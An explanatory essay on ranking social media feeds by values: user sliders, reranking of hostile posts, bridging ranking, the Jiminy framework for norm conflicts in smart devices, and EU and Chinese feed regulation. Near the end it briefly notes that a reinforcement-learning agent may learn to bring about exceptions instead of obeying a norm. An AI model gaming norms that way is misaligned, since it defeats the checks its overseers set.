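Accurate labels would be of little use if people could not see the difference in their feeds, so the first of two experiments tested whether they could. 141 American users of X installed a browser extension that collected posts from their "For You" feeds, and filled in a 57-item questionnaire about their values. They then compared two feeds side by side, four times. Both feeds showed the top 20 posts from the same pool of about 270. One used X's order, and the other ranked posts by a single value that mattered to the participant. Participants had to say which feed contained more of that value.

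Participants were right 76.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Results varied by value, though some of the groups were small. Participants recognised feeds ranked by caring 89.7% of the time, but those ranked by independent action only 62.0%. For respect, which Schwartz defines as avoiding upsetting or harming others, they did no better than chance (47.1%). This may be because people often show respect by what they leave out, so a respectful post looks much like any other harmless post.

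In the second experiment, 250 people set the sliders themselves. Depending on their group, they could move one, two, three, four, five or all 19. Those who moved one slider recognised their feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who moved more than one. Recognition did not fall much further beyond the second slider.

This drop is a problem for the method because few people care about only one value. A user who moves ten sliders has stated her wishes more fully but is less able to tell whether the software has followed them. Part of the difficulty may be that participants compared their feed with X's, which could already contain some of what they want. A smaller follow-up with 69 people used a randomly shuffled feed as the comparison instead, and those who could move all 19 sliders recognised their own feed 69.4% of the time.

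The experiments measured recognition, not preference. Nobody used the new feed for more than one session, so the results don't show whether people would choose it over X's or be better off with it. People's slider settings also depended on more than their values. In separate interviews, one participant raised Achievement because it brought up posts about AI. Another cared about nature but turned the nature slider down because she expected people on Twitter to "amplify the worst part of it".

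The researchers also compared the order of posts in the two kinds of feed, using a rank correlation that is 1 when two orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The average was 0.06 for the 47 people who could move every slider. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see.

That goes a little too far, because X had already selected every post in the pool. The correlation shows that X's ordering of those posts had almost nothing to do with these users' stated values, but it can't show whether the selection did. X might have chosen plenty of posts that suited Jeanne but ranked them poorly for her, or it might have left out most of the posts she would have liked. If it left them out, her sliders could do little, since they only rearrange what X supplies. A platform that applied the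 weights to all its posts could follow her wishes much more closely.

### How the list of values affects the answer

Nineteen values may be too few to express what people want from a feed. Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) offer a library of 78 in *Alexandria*. They began with 145 values from six published lists, three from psychology and the social sciences and three about online media. They removed values that are impossible to judge from a single post and merged those that usually appeared together. GPT-4o-mini labels each post 0, 1 or 2 on the values a user has chosen, and the software combines labels and weights as before. On a sample of 12 values, the model's labels differed from the human average by 0.45 points, while individual raters' labels differed from it by 0.61.

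Ten of the 12 people who tried both versions in interviews preferred the full library to a single list. In an experiment with 257 people, some had all 78 values and others had one of the six lists. Participants generally wanted more wisdom and usefulness and less spam. With the full library, many also turned down "Adherence to norms".

The list of values people were offered changed what they appeared to care about. Those who saw Equality on a short list gave it an average weight of 0.50, while those with the full library gave it 0.07. Kolluri and colleagues think people with more choice replaced it with more specific values, such as compassion or broad-mindedness. That is plausible, but it means a platform could change its users' stated priorities just by editing the list. If a company reported that its users gave equality little weight, the result might only reflect how many alternatives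 it had listed.

Some values cannot be on such a menu. Kolluri and colleagues had to leave out diversity of content because it is a property of a whole feed. Ten excellent posts about the same football match could each score highly, but together they would make a monotonous page. A formula that scores each post separately does not account for this, so a designer who wants variety needs another rule, like the one X uses to lower an author's second and third posts.

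### Moving hostile political posts down

Jeanne chooses her own weights, but researchers have also chosen a value on behalf of everyone in an experiment. Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, took a measure of anti-democratic attitudes from political science and used it to score posts. It has eight parts:

- hostility towards the other party's supporters
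- support for undemocratic practices
- support for political violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of other people
- unwillingness to mix with the other side
- biased judgement of politically contested facts

Trained raters first scored a prepared set of political posts by hand. The researchers then showed 1,380 American Democrats and Republicans different versions of the feed. Compared with a feed ranked by engagement, moving the worst posts down reduced hostility to the other party by a quarter of a standard deviation, and replacing them with other posts reduced it by a fifth. Both effects are small by the usual convention. GPT-4's scores correlated well with the raters' scores (0.75). When the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4's scores and 558 people, moving posts down had the same effect.

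Participants did not see the reordering or the removals as a threat to free speech. But they were reading a feed the researchers had assembled, and might have objected more if their own friends' posts had disappeared.

A later experiment used people's real feeds. It appeared first as a preprint by Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), and then in *Science* as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). During the 2024 US presidential campaign, 1,256 people used X for ten days with a browser extension installed. A political post counted as hostile if a language model found at least four of the eight attitudes in it, and such posts made up about a tenth of what people normally saw. The extension changed nothing for the first three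 days. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts down for some people and added more of them for others, while control groups kept X's order.

Participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended 2.48 degrees colder. According to the preprint, each change equals about three years of the long-term trend in American hostility between parties. The estimates are imprecise (the first effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees), but the two groups moved in opposite directions, as one would expect if the posts were responsible. Anger and sadness also changed while people were reading, but not measurably afterwards. Milli and colleagues similarly found that posts chosen by Twitter's engagement ranking made readers feel worse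 about the other side.

Jia, who worked on both experiments, told Northeastern University that the team was concerned about censorship and so had removed nothing. Anyone who scrolled far enough could still find the posts, which does make this different from removal. But people in the first group saw 91.2% fewer of them than their control group did, and most authors would find it hard to tell the difference.

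The measure also involves political judgement. Hardly anyone would object to moving down a call for violence, but other posts are harder to judge. A post might argue, with evidence, that one party's leaders tried to overturn an election, that people should not trust them and that the other party should refuse to work with them. It might show three of the attitudes (hostility, distrust and opposition to cooperation). If the model also mistook the evidence for bias, it would count a fourth and move down a post written in defence of democracy. The threshold of four makes such mistakes less likely but doesn't rule them out.

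A larger danger is that the method works equally well for any value. A government could order a platform to set Tradition and Lawfulness to 1 and Independent Thoughts to −1 for every user, and the software would demote dissent as efficiently as it demotes the Amazon post for Jeanne. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues recognise the risk that platforms or governments could force values on people this way. Users might not notice. When Piccardi and colleagues asked their participants afterwards, 74.2% said the extension had made no difference to their experience of X. Some of them were in the control groups, but a platform could probably still change everyone's weights without many complaints. Publishing the weights would at least let outsiders see the change.

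Letting users set the weights has its own drawback, since a user could remove all posts about caring from their feed. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far each user can change the amount of a value they see, relative to other users, though someone would have to choose those limits.

### Ranking by approval across groups

Another approach avoids choosing a value such as caring or tradition and instead promotes posts that opposing groups both approve of. Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, discuss this under the name "bridging-based ranking". *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, describes perhaps the simplest version, which ranks each item by its lowest approval rate in any group:

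score = min(a₁, a₂, …)

Here a₁ is the share of the first group that approves, a₂ the share of the second, and so on.

Suppose 100 cyclists and 100 drivers rate two posts about a road. The first is a demand that anyone who parks in the cycle lane lose their licence, and 95 cyclists and 15 drivers approve of it. The second is a report that the council has repaired a dangerous junction, and 50 cyclists and 45 drivers approve of it. If the software adds up approvals, the first post ranks higher, by 110 to 95. The second ranks higher if the software scores each post by the lower of the two groups' approval rates, which is 45% for the second post and 15% for the first.

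Because the score is the minimum of the two sides' approval, more approval from one side can't make up for dislike on the other. Even if all 100 cyclists approved of the demand, its score would stay at 15%. This removes the fixed rate of exchange that Li and Gao criticised in engagement ranking and that Jeanne's sliders still have.

X uses a more elaborate method for Community Notes, which are short explanations that users attach to other people's posts. Roughly speaking, X shows a note to everyone only if people on both sides of the political spectrum rate it as helpful. The software estimates how much of a note's approval comes from raters on its own side and how much is independent of side. It uses only the second part, called the note's intercept. A note that the left rates as helpful and the right rates as unhelpful therefore gets a low intercept, however many people on the left rate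 it.

Cross-group approval is still a norm, and someone has to decide which divisions matter. If the software compared shopkeepers with residents instead of cyclists with drivers, a different post might rank first. Approval from both sides also doesn't make a post true. An accurate report that drivers had caused most of the accidents on the road might please 90 cyclists but only 20 drivers, and would rank below the news about the junction. That may be acceptable for a feed meant to reduce hostility, but it would be a poor way to rank answers to a question about road safety.

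### A six-month test on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of such rankings. Between September 2024 and February 2025, the researchers used a browser extension to test five alternative rankings of Facebook, X and Reddit feeds, three of which had won a competition among researchers. They randomly assigned each of 9,386 Americans to one of the alternatives or to the platforms' usual ranking. The main measure was affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

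| Ranking | What it changed | Fall in polarisation (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Constructive posts up | Moved up posts and comments showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Constructive up, hostile down | Did the same, and moved down insults and outrage | 0.042 |
| Challenging stereotypes | Replaced political posts with surprising ones, such as a conservative supporting a Democrat | Not significant |
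| Approval from both parties | Replaced political posts with ones that both sides should find worthwhile | Not significant |
| Added news | Inserted posts from 95 reliable outlets of varied politics | 0.044 |

Across all five, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings towards the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees on the 100-degree scale. This is a very small change, and the researchers tested ten main outcomes, so one was more likely to look significant by chance. But all five estimates were in the same direction, and the effect was similar in size to the one Piccardi and colleagues found. The extension worked only on desktop computers, while people do most of their reading on phones, so a platform that changed its own ranking might have a larger effect.

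The gap narrowed partly because participants felt cooler towards their own party. On this measure, that counts as progress, as does feeling warmer towards the other side, but not everyone would agree that liking one's own party less is an improvement. The researchers found no significant change in empathy with the other side, support for political violence, well-being or knowledge of the news.

The ranking by approval from both parties used GPT-4o-mini's estimates instead of people's actual approval. The model estimated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how "valuable, interesting, and engaging" an average Republican and an average Democrat would find each post. A post needed a score of at least 3 for both parties, and the software favoured posts whose lower score was highest. Stray and colleagues did not systematically validate these estimates, so the model may have relied on stereotypes of each party's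 supporters. The weak result is therefore little evidence against ranking by real approval.

Companies often worry that such changes will drive users away. On average, participants spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. The changes seem to have done little or no harm to X at least, although ranking by approval from both parties did reduce the time people spent there.

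Participants also reported slightly worse experiences overall, mainly because of the added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes. Both rankings added posts from accounts they did not follow, and the second also removed political posts they might have valued. Unlike Jeanne, these participants had no sliders to reduce the number of new posts.

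## Reasoning from the conflicting norms of family, maker and law

Sliders for values work well enough when a feed has to suit one person. A home assistant may have to deal with several parties who disagree, none of whom has an obvious right to overrule the others. In *Building Jiminy Cricket*, Liao and colleagues imagine a house that has detected a teenager smoking marijuana. What the house does affects three such parties, or stakeholders: the family, the manufacturer and the legal system. It can tell nobody, tell only the parents, or tell both the parents and the police.

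The stakeholders can't all be available whenever this happens, so the software contains an "avatar" for each of them, a program that stores the stakeholder's norms and builds arguments from them. The avatars form a council that acts as a conscience, like Jiminy Cricket in Pinocchio. Liao and colleagues want the council to decide by comparing arguments, rather than by majority vote or by always siding with the law or the owner.

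### From norms to arguments

Each norm comes with the value or values it serves:

| Stakeholder | Norm | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Family | A child who smokes marijuana is behaving badly | Health |
| Family | If a child behaves badly, tell the parents | Responsibility |
| Family | Once the parents know, do not tell the police | Autonomy |
| Manufacturer | Do good to customers | Customers' good |
| Manufacturer | Obey the law | Legality |
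| Manufacturer | To do good to customers, do not report them to the police unless the law requires it | Privacy |
| Law | A minor who smokes marijuana is behaving illegally | Health, legality |
| Law | If someone behaves illegally, tell the police | Legality |

The teenager, who is also part of the family, adds the claim that smoking for a medical purpose does not count as illegal. This claim is not tied to a value.

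The software combines these norms with what the sensors report to build five arguments:

| Argument | Content | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A (parents) | Do not call the police, because this is bad behaviour for the parents to deal with | B |
| B (law) | Call the police, because this is illegal behaviour | A and C |
| C (manufacturer) | Do not call the police, because that would not be good for customers | B |
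| D (teenager) | The smoking is medical, so one cannot infer that it is illegal | B |
| E (observation) | The smoking is recreational | D |

The conclusions of A and C contradict B's, so A and C attack B and B attacks them. D attacks B's step from "smoking marijuana" to "illegal", and B does not attack D in return. D does not dispute that the teenager is smoking or that the police should hear about crimes. E attacks D's assumption that the smoking is medical. None of the five arguments opposes telling the parents, so the dispute is only about telling the police.

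Turning norms into attacks takes judgement, and one of these attacks is questionable. The manufacturer opposes reporting customers "unless the law requires it", and the law's second norm does require it. C should therefore yield to B rather than attack it. This does not change the outcomes here, because A still attacks B, but a similar error could change the decision in another case.

### Two defensible outcomes

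The next step is to find sets of arguments that a reasonable person could accept together. A set is conflict-free if no argument in it attacks another. A conflict-free set is admissible if, whenever an outside argument attacks a member, some member attacks that argument in return. The software looks for the largest admissible sets, which would stop being admissible if any other argument were added.

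Nothing attacks E, so E belongs in every such set. E attacks D, and no argument attacks E to defend D, so D is out. Of the remaining three, B conflicts with both A and C, which do not conflict with each other. That leaves two possibilities:

- **{B, E}: call the police.** A, C and D all attack B. B attacks A and C in return, and E attacks D.
- **{A, C, E}: do not call the police.** Only B attacks A and C, and both attack it in return.

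Each set is consistent and can answer every objection, so logic alone cannot choose between them.

### How a ranking of values breaks the tie

Liao and colleagues choose between the sets by comparing the values behind them. In their example, the values are, from most to least important, legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, customers' good and health. The set {B, E} serves legality and health, while {A, C, E} serves responsibility, privacy, autonomy, customers' good and health. E is a statement of fact and adds no value to either set.

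Under the democratic principle, one set of values ranks at least as high as another if, for every value in the second, the first contains one that is at least as important. The set of values for calling the police ranks at least as high as the set against, because legality is at least as important as every value in the opposing set. The reverse does not hold, because the opposing set contains nothing as important as legality, so the house calls the police.

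Now suppose that legality and responsibility swap places in the ranking, while the facts, norms and arguments stay the same. Responsibility now outranks both legality and health, so the set against calling the police, which contains responsibility, passes, and the set for calling them, which relies on legality and health, fails. The house tells the parents and does not call the police.

The name "democratic" is misleading because, when all the values stand in a single order, this test only compares the most important value on each side. The family and the manufacturer could add ten more values below legality and still lose. A stakeholder would do better to link one of its norms to the top value. If the parents could get the system to count keeping the police out as serving legality, they would at least get a tie.

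Liao and colleagues also consider an "elitist" principle, which, when all values are ranked in a single order, amounts to comparing the least important value on each side. Health is the lowest value in both sets, so the result is a tie. But under this principle, an argument can weaken the side it supports. Customers' good enters the set against calling the police only through the manufacturer's argument. If it ranked below health, that argument would give the set the lower minimum, and the house would call the police.

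### Three ways of resolving a dilemma

A fixed ranking works only if people agree on it, which is unlikely when they are already arguing about values. *The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) therefore does not use one. Its software first checks whether any stakeholder's norms apply to the situation. If some do and all the stakeholders recommend the same action, the software recommends that action. If the stakeholders disagree, it tries three methods in turn.

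The main example is a smart speaker that collects data about its users and finds signs of a serious danger to society. The user wants the speaker to protect privacy, but also to report such dangers. The law requires the speaker to comply with the law in general, and companies doing business in Norway to comply with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation. The manufacturer wants the speaker to collect data without permission once it detects a danger. The manufacturer also supplies a norm that classifies rather than requires, under which being registered in Norway counts as doing business there.

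The first method combines all the stakeholders' arguments and lets them attack one another, which can settle a dispute if one stakeholder's argument defeats another's. Here it leaves two outcomes: either the speaker collects data without permission and reports the danger, or it protects privacy. Neither includes the duty to comply with the law. Liao and colleagues count the conflicts over that duty as solved at this stage, but they are solved only in the sense that the duty has been eliminated.

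The second method combines the norms themselves, so the software can build arguments that no single stakeholder could have made. The manufacturer's norm about registration and the law's norm about the GDPR together imply that this manufacturer must comply with the GDPR. The extra argument makes things worse here, because it raises the number of possible outcomes from two to three. A variant of the example replaces the law's norm about the GDPR with a permission not to protect users' privacy. A permission works as an exception to a duty and so overrides it. The combined norms then give a single answer, which is to comply with the law and report the danger.

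If both methods fail, the software applies its own norms about which stakeholder takes precedence in which circumstances. In the example, the law takes precedence over the manufacturer when a device collects user data, and over the user when the device has found a danger. The speaker therefore reports the danger, complies with the law and the GDPR, and does not protect the user's privacy. If there had been no danger, the user would have taken precedence over the law. A safeguard prevents a stakeholder from gaining precedence by describing the situation in a way that another stakeholder disputes, such as claiming that there is a danger.

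Even this may not produce a single answer. The software can then let the device choose, or pass on the duties from a set of outcomes that do not contradict one another. Each method also greatly increases the number of possible outcomes to check. Liao and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car, which has little time to decide, could stop checking at a deadline and use the best recommendation so far.

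In the smoking case, combining everyone's arguments would leave the same two outcomes. Combining the norms might remove the manufacturer's objection, because its exception for legal requirements would apply, but the parents' objection would remain. The decision would depend on a norm about precedence. Liao and colleagues mention one under which the law prevails in life-threatening situations, but that would hardly cover a teenager smoking marijuana. Somebody would have to write another norm, perhaps that the family takes precedence when a child's conduct at home endangers nobody else. That norm would decide the case, as the ranking of values did in 2019.

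### How the system explains itself

In the 2019 version, the house can explain to a parent why the police have come: it observed a child smoking marijuana, this counts as illegal, and illegal behaviour should be reported to the police. It can also answer the objections by explaining that it rejected D because it accepted E, and rejected A and C because it accepted B.

The answer about A and C is circular, because the house could accept B only by rejecting both. The ranking of values decided the matter, and Liao and colleagues include it in the explanation. The parent would learn that the house ranked legality above responsibility, but not why it should have done so.

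The 2023 version emphasises explaining why the system rejected an alternative, by finding the argument for that alternative and showing what defeated it. If a user asks why the speaker did not protect her privacy, it can reply that the argument for complying with the law prevailed because it had detected a danger, and the law takes precedence over the user when there is danger. Unlike a language model's justification, this explanation always describes the calculation that produced the decision, so someone who disagrees can identify the norm, fact or ranking to challenge.

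### Who decides what comes first

In 2019 Liao and colleagues assumed the system would be given its ranking of values. They expected certification authorities to supply the ranking when approving a product, but thought users could set it themselves if the system was not critical. A smart home is less critical than an aircraft's autopilot, so the parents might well be allowed to put responsibility first. The system would then never call the police about their child's smoking, even if the law required it. The teenager, who has the most to lose, would probably have no say in the ranking.

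The 2023 version replaces the ranking with norms about precedence, but also takes these as given. This is an improvement, since people may find it easier to agree on who should prevail in an emergency than on whether legality matters more than privacy in general. But whoever writes the norms about precedence still ultimately decides who prevails. Liao and colleagues also consider giving users an "off" switch, which would leave the device free to take any action it had planned and make whoever controls the switch more powerful than any of the stakeholders.

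The order in which stakeholders submit their norms could also matter. Liao and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that a user who writes norms after seeing those of the manufacturer and the law may have an unfair advantage.

### What a sensor error would do

The house calls the police only if it has E, the observation that the smoking is recreational. Without E, nothing attacks D, and D defeats B. The only outcome is then {A, C, D}, so the house does not call the police, no matter how anyone ranks the values. If the teenager is smoking for medical reasons and the house wrongly classifies the smoking as recreational, it may report a patient to the police.

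This is a lot to rest on one observation. A sensor may recognise marijuana smoke, but it can't detect why someone is smoking. The system also gives nobody a way to dispute the sensor readings. Nothing attacks E in the 2019 example, and in the 2023 version all the stakeholders share the same basic facts, which take priority over every norm. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis that builds on Jiminy, Alcaraz (2026) criticises Jiminy for having no way to handle uncertainty. One remedy would be to require more certainty before calling the police than before telling the parents, because a mistaken call to the police is harder to undo.

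### Where the norms would come from

Laws are already written down, but manufacturers and families would have to write out their norms. In the simplest method that Liao and colleagues describe, an engineer gives each stakeholder a table of situations, and the stakeholder marks whether the device should alert the authorities, alert the household or do nothing. The table records the stakeholder's own answers, whereas predicting a user's norms relies on the answers of similar people. But the table has to be short, and it covers only situations that somebody has foreseen.

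Laws need interpretation too. The example assumes that the police should hear about any illegal behaviour, but a legal system can forbid marijuana without obliging a household to report it. If the law merely allowed the house to call the police, B would no longer establish a duty to do so, and most of the dilemma would disappear. An engineer who translated the law carelessly could therefore introduce a conflict that the actual law does not create.

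Alcaraz also notes that stakeholders may not want to disclose their norms. A manufacturer might have to reveal how its product works or what it has agreed with other companies, and other stakeholders could use this against it. To reduce the work of writing everything by hand, Alcaraz's thesis offers an algorithm that learns the exceptions to a known norm from data about how people behave. The algorithm would still need enough examples, and people do not always do what they think they should.

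In an extended abstract of *The Jiminy Advisor*, Liao, Pardo and colleagues argue against having the stakeholders settle these conflicts before the device goes on sale, because stakeholders can change during its lifetime. The situations still have to be known in advance, but if a family sells the house, the new owners can replace the old family's norms without anyone having to rewrite those of the manufacturer or the law.

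### Whether anyone has built it

Liao and colleagues work through their examples on paper, and no company appears to have used the system in a product. They acknowledge in the extended abstract that, beyond the obvious engineering problems, the shortcomings of any such method are still difficult to evaluate.

Alcaraz's thesis comes closest to a test, adapting Jiminy for a simulated taxi that learns by trial and error. In one example, the taxi must not stop on the road. The taxi company's avatar argues for an exception so that passengers can get in and out, and the law's avatar argues against it if there is a parking space nearby. Unlike in the original Jiminy, these avatars judge the taxi's actions afterward instead of approving them beforehand. The taxi counts violations separately from its reward for doing its job, so that a large enough reward can't cancel out a violation. Alcaraz also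 warns that such a system may learn to bring about an exception instead of obeying the norm. A family home is very different from this simulation, because the facts are harder to establish and people disagree about what they mean.

### Whether language models could draft the arguments

In 2019, Liao and colleagues had no good way for an avatar to construct new arguments in unforeseen situations. Language models can now do much of this. Given the family's norms and a description of the situation, a model could easily write argument A and might also identify an exception to the manufacturer's norm. Alcaraz suggests letting language models conduct the debate, with a formal record so that others can check its logic.

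A model may need prompting to consider everyone, however. *Narration-of-Thought* (Cooper and Velásquez, 2026) tested four models on 100 everyday dilemmas. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, up to 31% of a model's answers named no more than one affected party. When the models were told to list the stakeholders, consider consequences and state uncertainties before deciding, that share fell to under 1%. The share of answers that expressed no uncertainty also fell, from as much as 72% to between 1% and 24%, depending on the model. But a model can name the teenager as a stakeholder without arguing well on the teenager's behalf.

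A model might also argue better for some stakeholders than for others. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models are more persuasive when they argue for what they already believe. This would matter less in Jiminy than in an ordinary debate, because the software's result depends on which arguments attack which, not on how eloquent they are. The greater danger is that a model leaves an argument out. If the smoking really were medical and the model failed to write D, the teenager's best defence, the house might call the police. A family could reduce this risk by reading the arguments for a few imagined cases before switching the system on, and the teenager should be one of the readers.

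## Laws that set norms for feeds

In the hypothetical home that detects a teenager smoking, the law is one of three stakeholders, and the family can outrank it. Companies that run feeds have less choice, because breaking the law can cost them billions. Lawmakers in the European Union, China and the United States have all set rules for these companies, but with different ideas of what a feed is.

A fifteen-year-old girl might linger on "what I eat in a day" videos, in which people film their meals. The videos are legal, and any one of them is probably harmless. But the feed's software counts her lingering as interest and shows her more, until she sees little except dieting. In the EU, a large platform has to find out whether its feed does this to people, and reduce the harm. In China, it also has to promote values the government approves of. In California, it may not use her past behaviour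 to select videos for her unless a parent agrees.

### The duties in Europe's Digital Services Act

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language, including which criteria matter most and why. X's August 2026 list of weights would not meet this standard by itself, because it gives numbers without reasons. A company might comply by stating that it favours videos people watch for longer because this suggests they enjoy them, but that explanation would not warn the girl that her feed was narrowing.

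Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess "systemic risks", including risks to minors and to users' physical and mental well-being (Article 34). They must reduce those risks through reasonable, proportionate and effective measures (Article 35). They must also offer at least one version of their recommendations that does not use profiling, the automated analysis of a person's data to predict what they will like (Article 38).

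An EU official said that only 0.2% of TikTok's users choose the non-personalised feed, according to mitk.am's *ԵՄ-ն մեղադրում է TikTok-ին «ճագարի անցքեր» ստեղծող ալգորիթմ մշակելու մեջ* (2026). Some of the rest presumably prefer the personalised feed, but others may not know that they have a choice.

The Act makes companies responsible for the effects of their designs, including unintended ones. It does not specify what belongs at the top of a feed, and it is not based on the idea that a feed expresses the opinions of the company or anyone else.

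### The cases against TikTok and Meta

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties against the largest platforms. It first publishes preliminary findings, and the company may examine the evidence and reply. If the Commission then confirms its view, it can impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. In 2026 it issued three sets of preliminary findings about the design of feeds:

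| Findings | Changes the Commission asked for |
|---|---|
| TikTok, 6 February | Disable infinite scroll over time, add effective screen-time breaks (including at night), adapt the recommender system |
| Meta, 10 July | Turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective breaks, make the recommender system less focused on engagement |
| TikTok, 6 November | Stop using viewing time as a signal, rely more on stated preferences, make controls easier to find, test the algorithm regularly |

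The European Commission's February findings, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), concern features that keep supplying new videos and put users into "autopilot mode". The Commission objected that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. Users could easily dismiss its screen-time reminders, and parents needed time and skill to use its parental controls. The findings on Instagram and Facebook, in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), are much the same.

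TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*. Meta also disputes the findings against it, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*, which puts the largest possible fine at more than €12 billion.

Neither case has reached a final decision. Meta's was still open at the start of December 2026. By early November, the Commission had accused TikTok five times of breaking EU rules but had not fined it. It had closed one of those cases, about advertising, after TikTok agreed to changes. So far, nobody has ordered either company to give up infinite scroll.

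The legal basis of the Commission's Meta findings is also open to challenge. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls it contestable and considers the decision easier to understand as strategy and symbolism. The Act does not mention addictive design or define "systemic risk". The legal scholar Cecilia Isola argues in *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA* (2026) that the Act's reference to mental well-being strongly suggests that it covers such designs. She cites a 2023 resolution in which the European Parliament named endless scrolling and autoplay and asked the Commission to act under Articles 34 and 35. But in the same resolution Parliament complained that EU law did not sufficiently address addictive design, which gives the companies some support. A general duty lets regulators deal with designs that lawmakers did not foresee, but it gives engineers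 little warning of which designs regulators will reject.

### What TikTok's "rabbit holes" case asks of a ranking

The November findings deal most directly with ranking. They concern "rabbit holes", in which watching one kind of video brings more of the same. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials described the case as the first direct challenge by EU regulators to a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. The officials chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules because their complaint was about repetition.

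The Commission found that TikTok's "not interested" button stops working after a while. According to Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*, the Commission attributes this to the algorithm giving viewing time more weight than users' express choices. As a hypothetical example, suppose a feed adds 2 points to a subject whenever a user watches a video about it to the end, and subtracts 5 when she taps "not interested". If she watches four diet videos to the end and then taps the button, dieting keeps 3 points, and the next one she finishes raises it to 5. If viewing time didn't count, the tap would leave dieting at −5.

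The Commission's request rests on the norm that what people say they want should count for more than what they watch. This would help someone trying to get away from diet videos more than it would help a girl with an eating disorder who likes every one and searches for more. To protect her, the company would have to judge that the videos are bad for her whatever she says, which is a different, more paternalistic norm.

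TikTok replied that the Commission had made "fundamentally inaccurate" statements and that TikTok gives users direct control over what they see, according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. It also has "dispersion" models meant to avoid long runs of similar videos. Isola's *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (2026) examined TikTok's assessment of this risk in its 2025 report to regulators. TikTok rated the risk from online engagement as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. But it supported the lower rating partly with figures on videos it had removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Dispersion applies to videos that TikTok leaves up, so we can't tell from those figures whether the girl would still get a fifth diet video in a row. TikTok also did not state how much repetition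 it tolerates.

The Commission's investigators studied internal documents and about 20,000 videos, with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. One official told reporters that they had enough information without the exact algorithm. The code audit of X could show which reactions the system predicts but not what people end up seeing, which this kind of test examines directly. The Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't prepare for them, but this also makes it hard for outsiders to check its conclusions.

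### The Digital Fairness Act and the KIDS Act

On 11 November 2026 the Commission formally proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices. It would apply to businesses of every size, and the Commission could fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover for widespread infringements, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

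The rule most relevant to feeds in the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act would let adults switch off features that encourage excessive use. A&O Shearman's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) lists autoplay, unprompted notifications, "streaks" that reward daily visits, and simulated relationships, such as those with chatbots. The proposal would also ban interfaces that deceive or manipulate people. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the Commission's proposed power to add to the list of banned practices, but want it to cover offline practices too.

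People tend to keep default settings, so an off switch is a weaker remedy than turning autoplay off by default, as the Commission wants Meta to do. The proposal therefore treats heavy use by adults mainly as their own decision, while the findings against Meta attribute it partly to the design.

The proposal is not yet law. Kennedy van der Laan's *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) noted on 4 December that it still had to go through the EU's legislative procedure. Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026) found no timetable for adopting it. If it is adopted, businesses would have twelve months before the rules applied.

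A separate proposal from September, the KIDS Act, would forbid platforms to rely solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Officials told reporters that the TikTok investigation directly inspired this rule. Because of the word "solely", a platform could comply by adding one other signal with a tiny weight and leave the girl's feed almost unchanged, unless the final text prevents it.

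### China's rules name the values

China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect on 1 March 2022. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued them with three other government bodies. The European law lists harms to avoid, while Article 6 of the Chinese rules also specifies what a feed should promote. Companies must uphold "mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy", an official phrase for uplifting content that fits the Communist Party's aims. Article 11 requires them to display content that agrees with mainstream values prominently, such as on home pages, trending lists and pop-up windows.

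Other articles are closer to Europe's rules. Companies must publish the basic principles and purposes of their algorithms and let people turn off personalized recommendations. They must also let users choose or delete the labels the software has attached to them, so the girl could remove "dieting" from her profile. Article 8 forbids algorithms that lead people into addiction or excessive spending. Article 12 encourages companies to break up runs of similar items, which TikTok says its dispersion models do.

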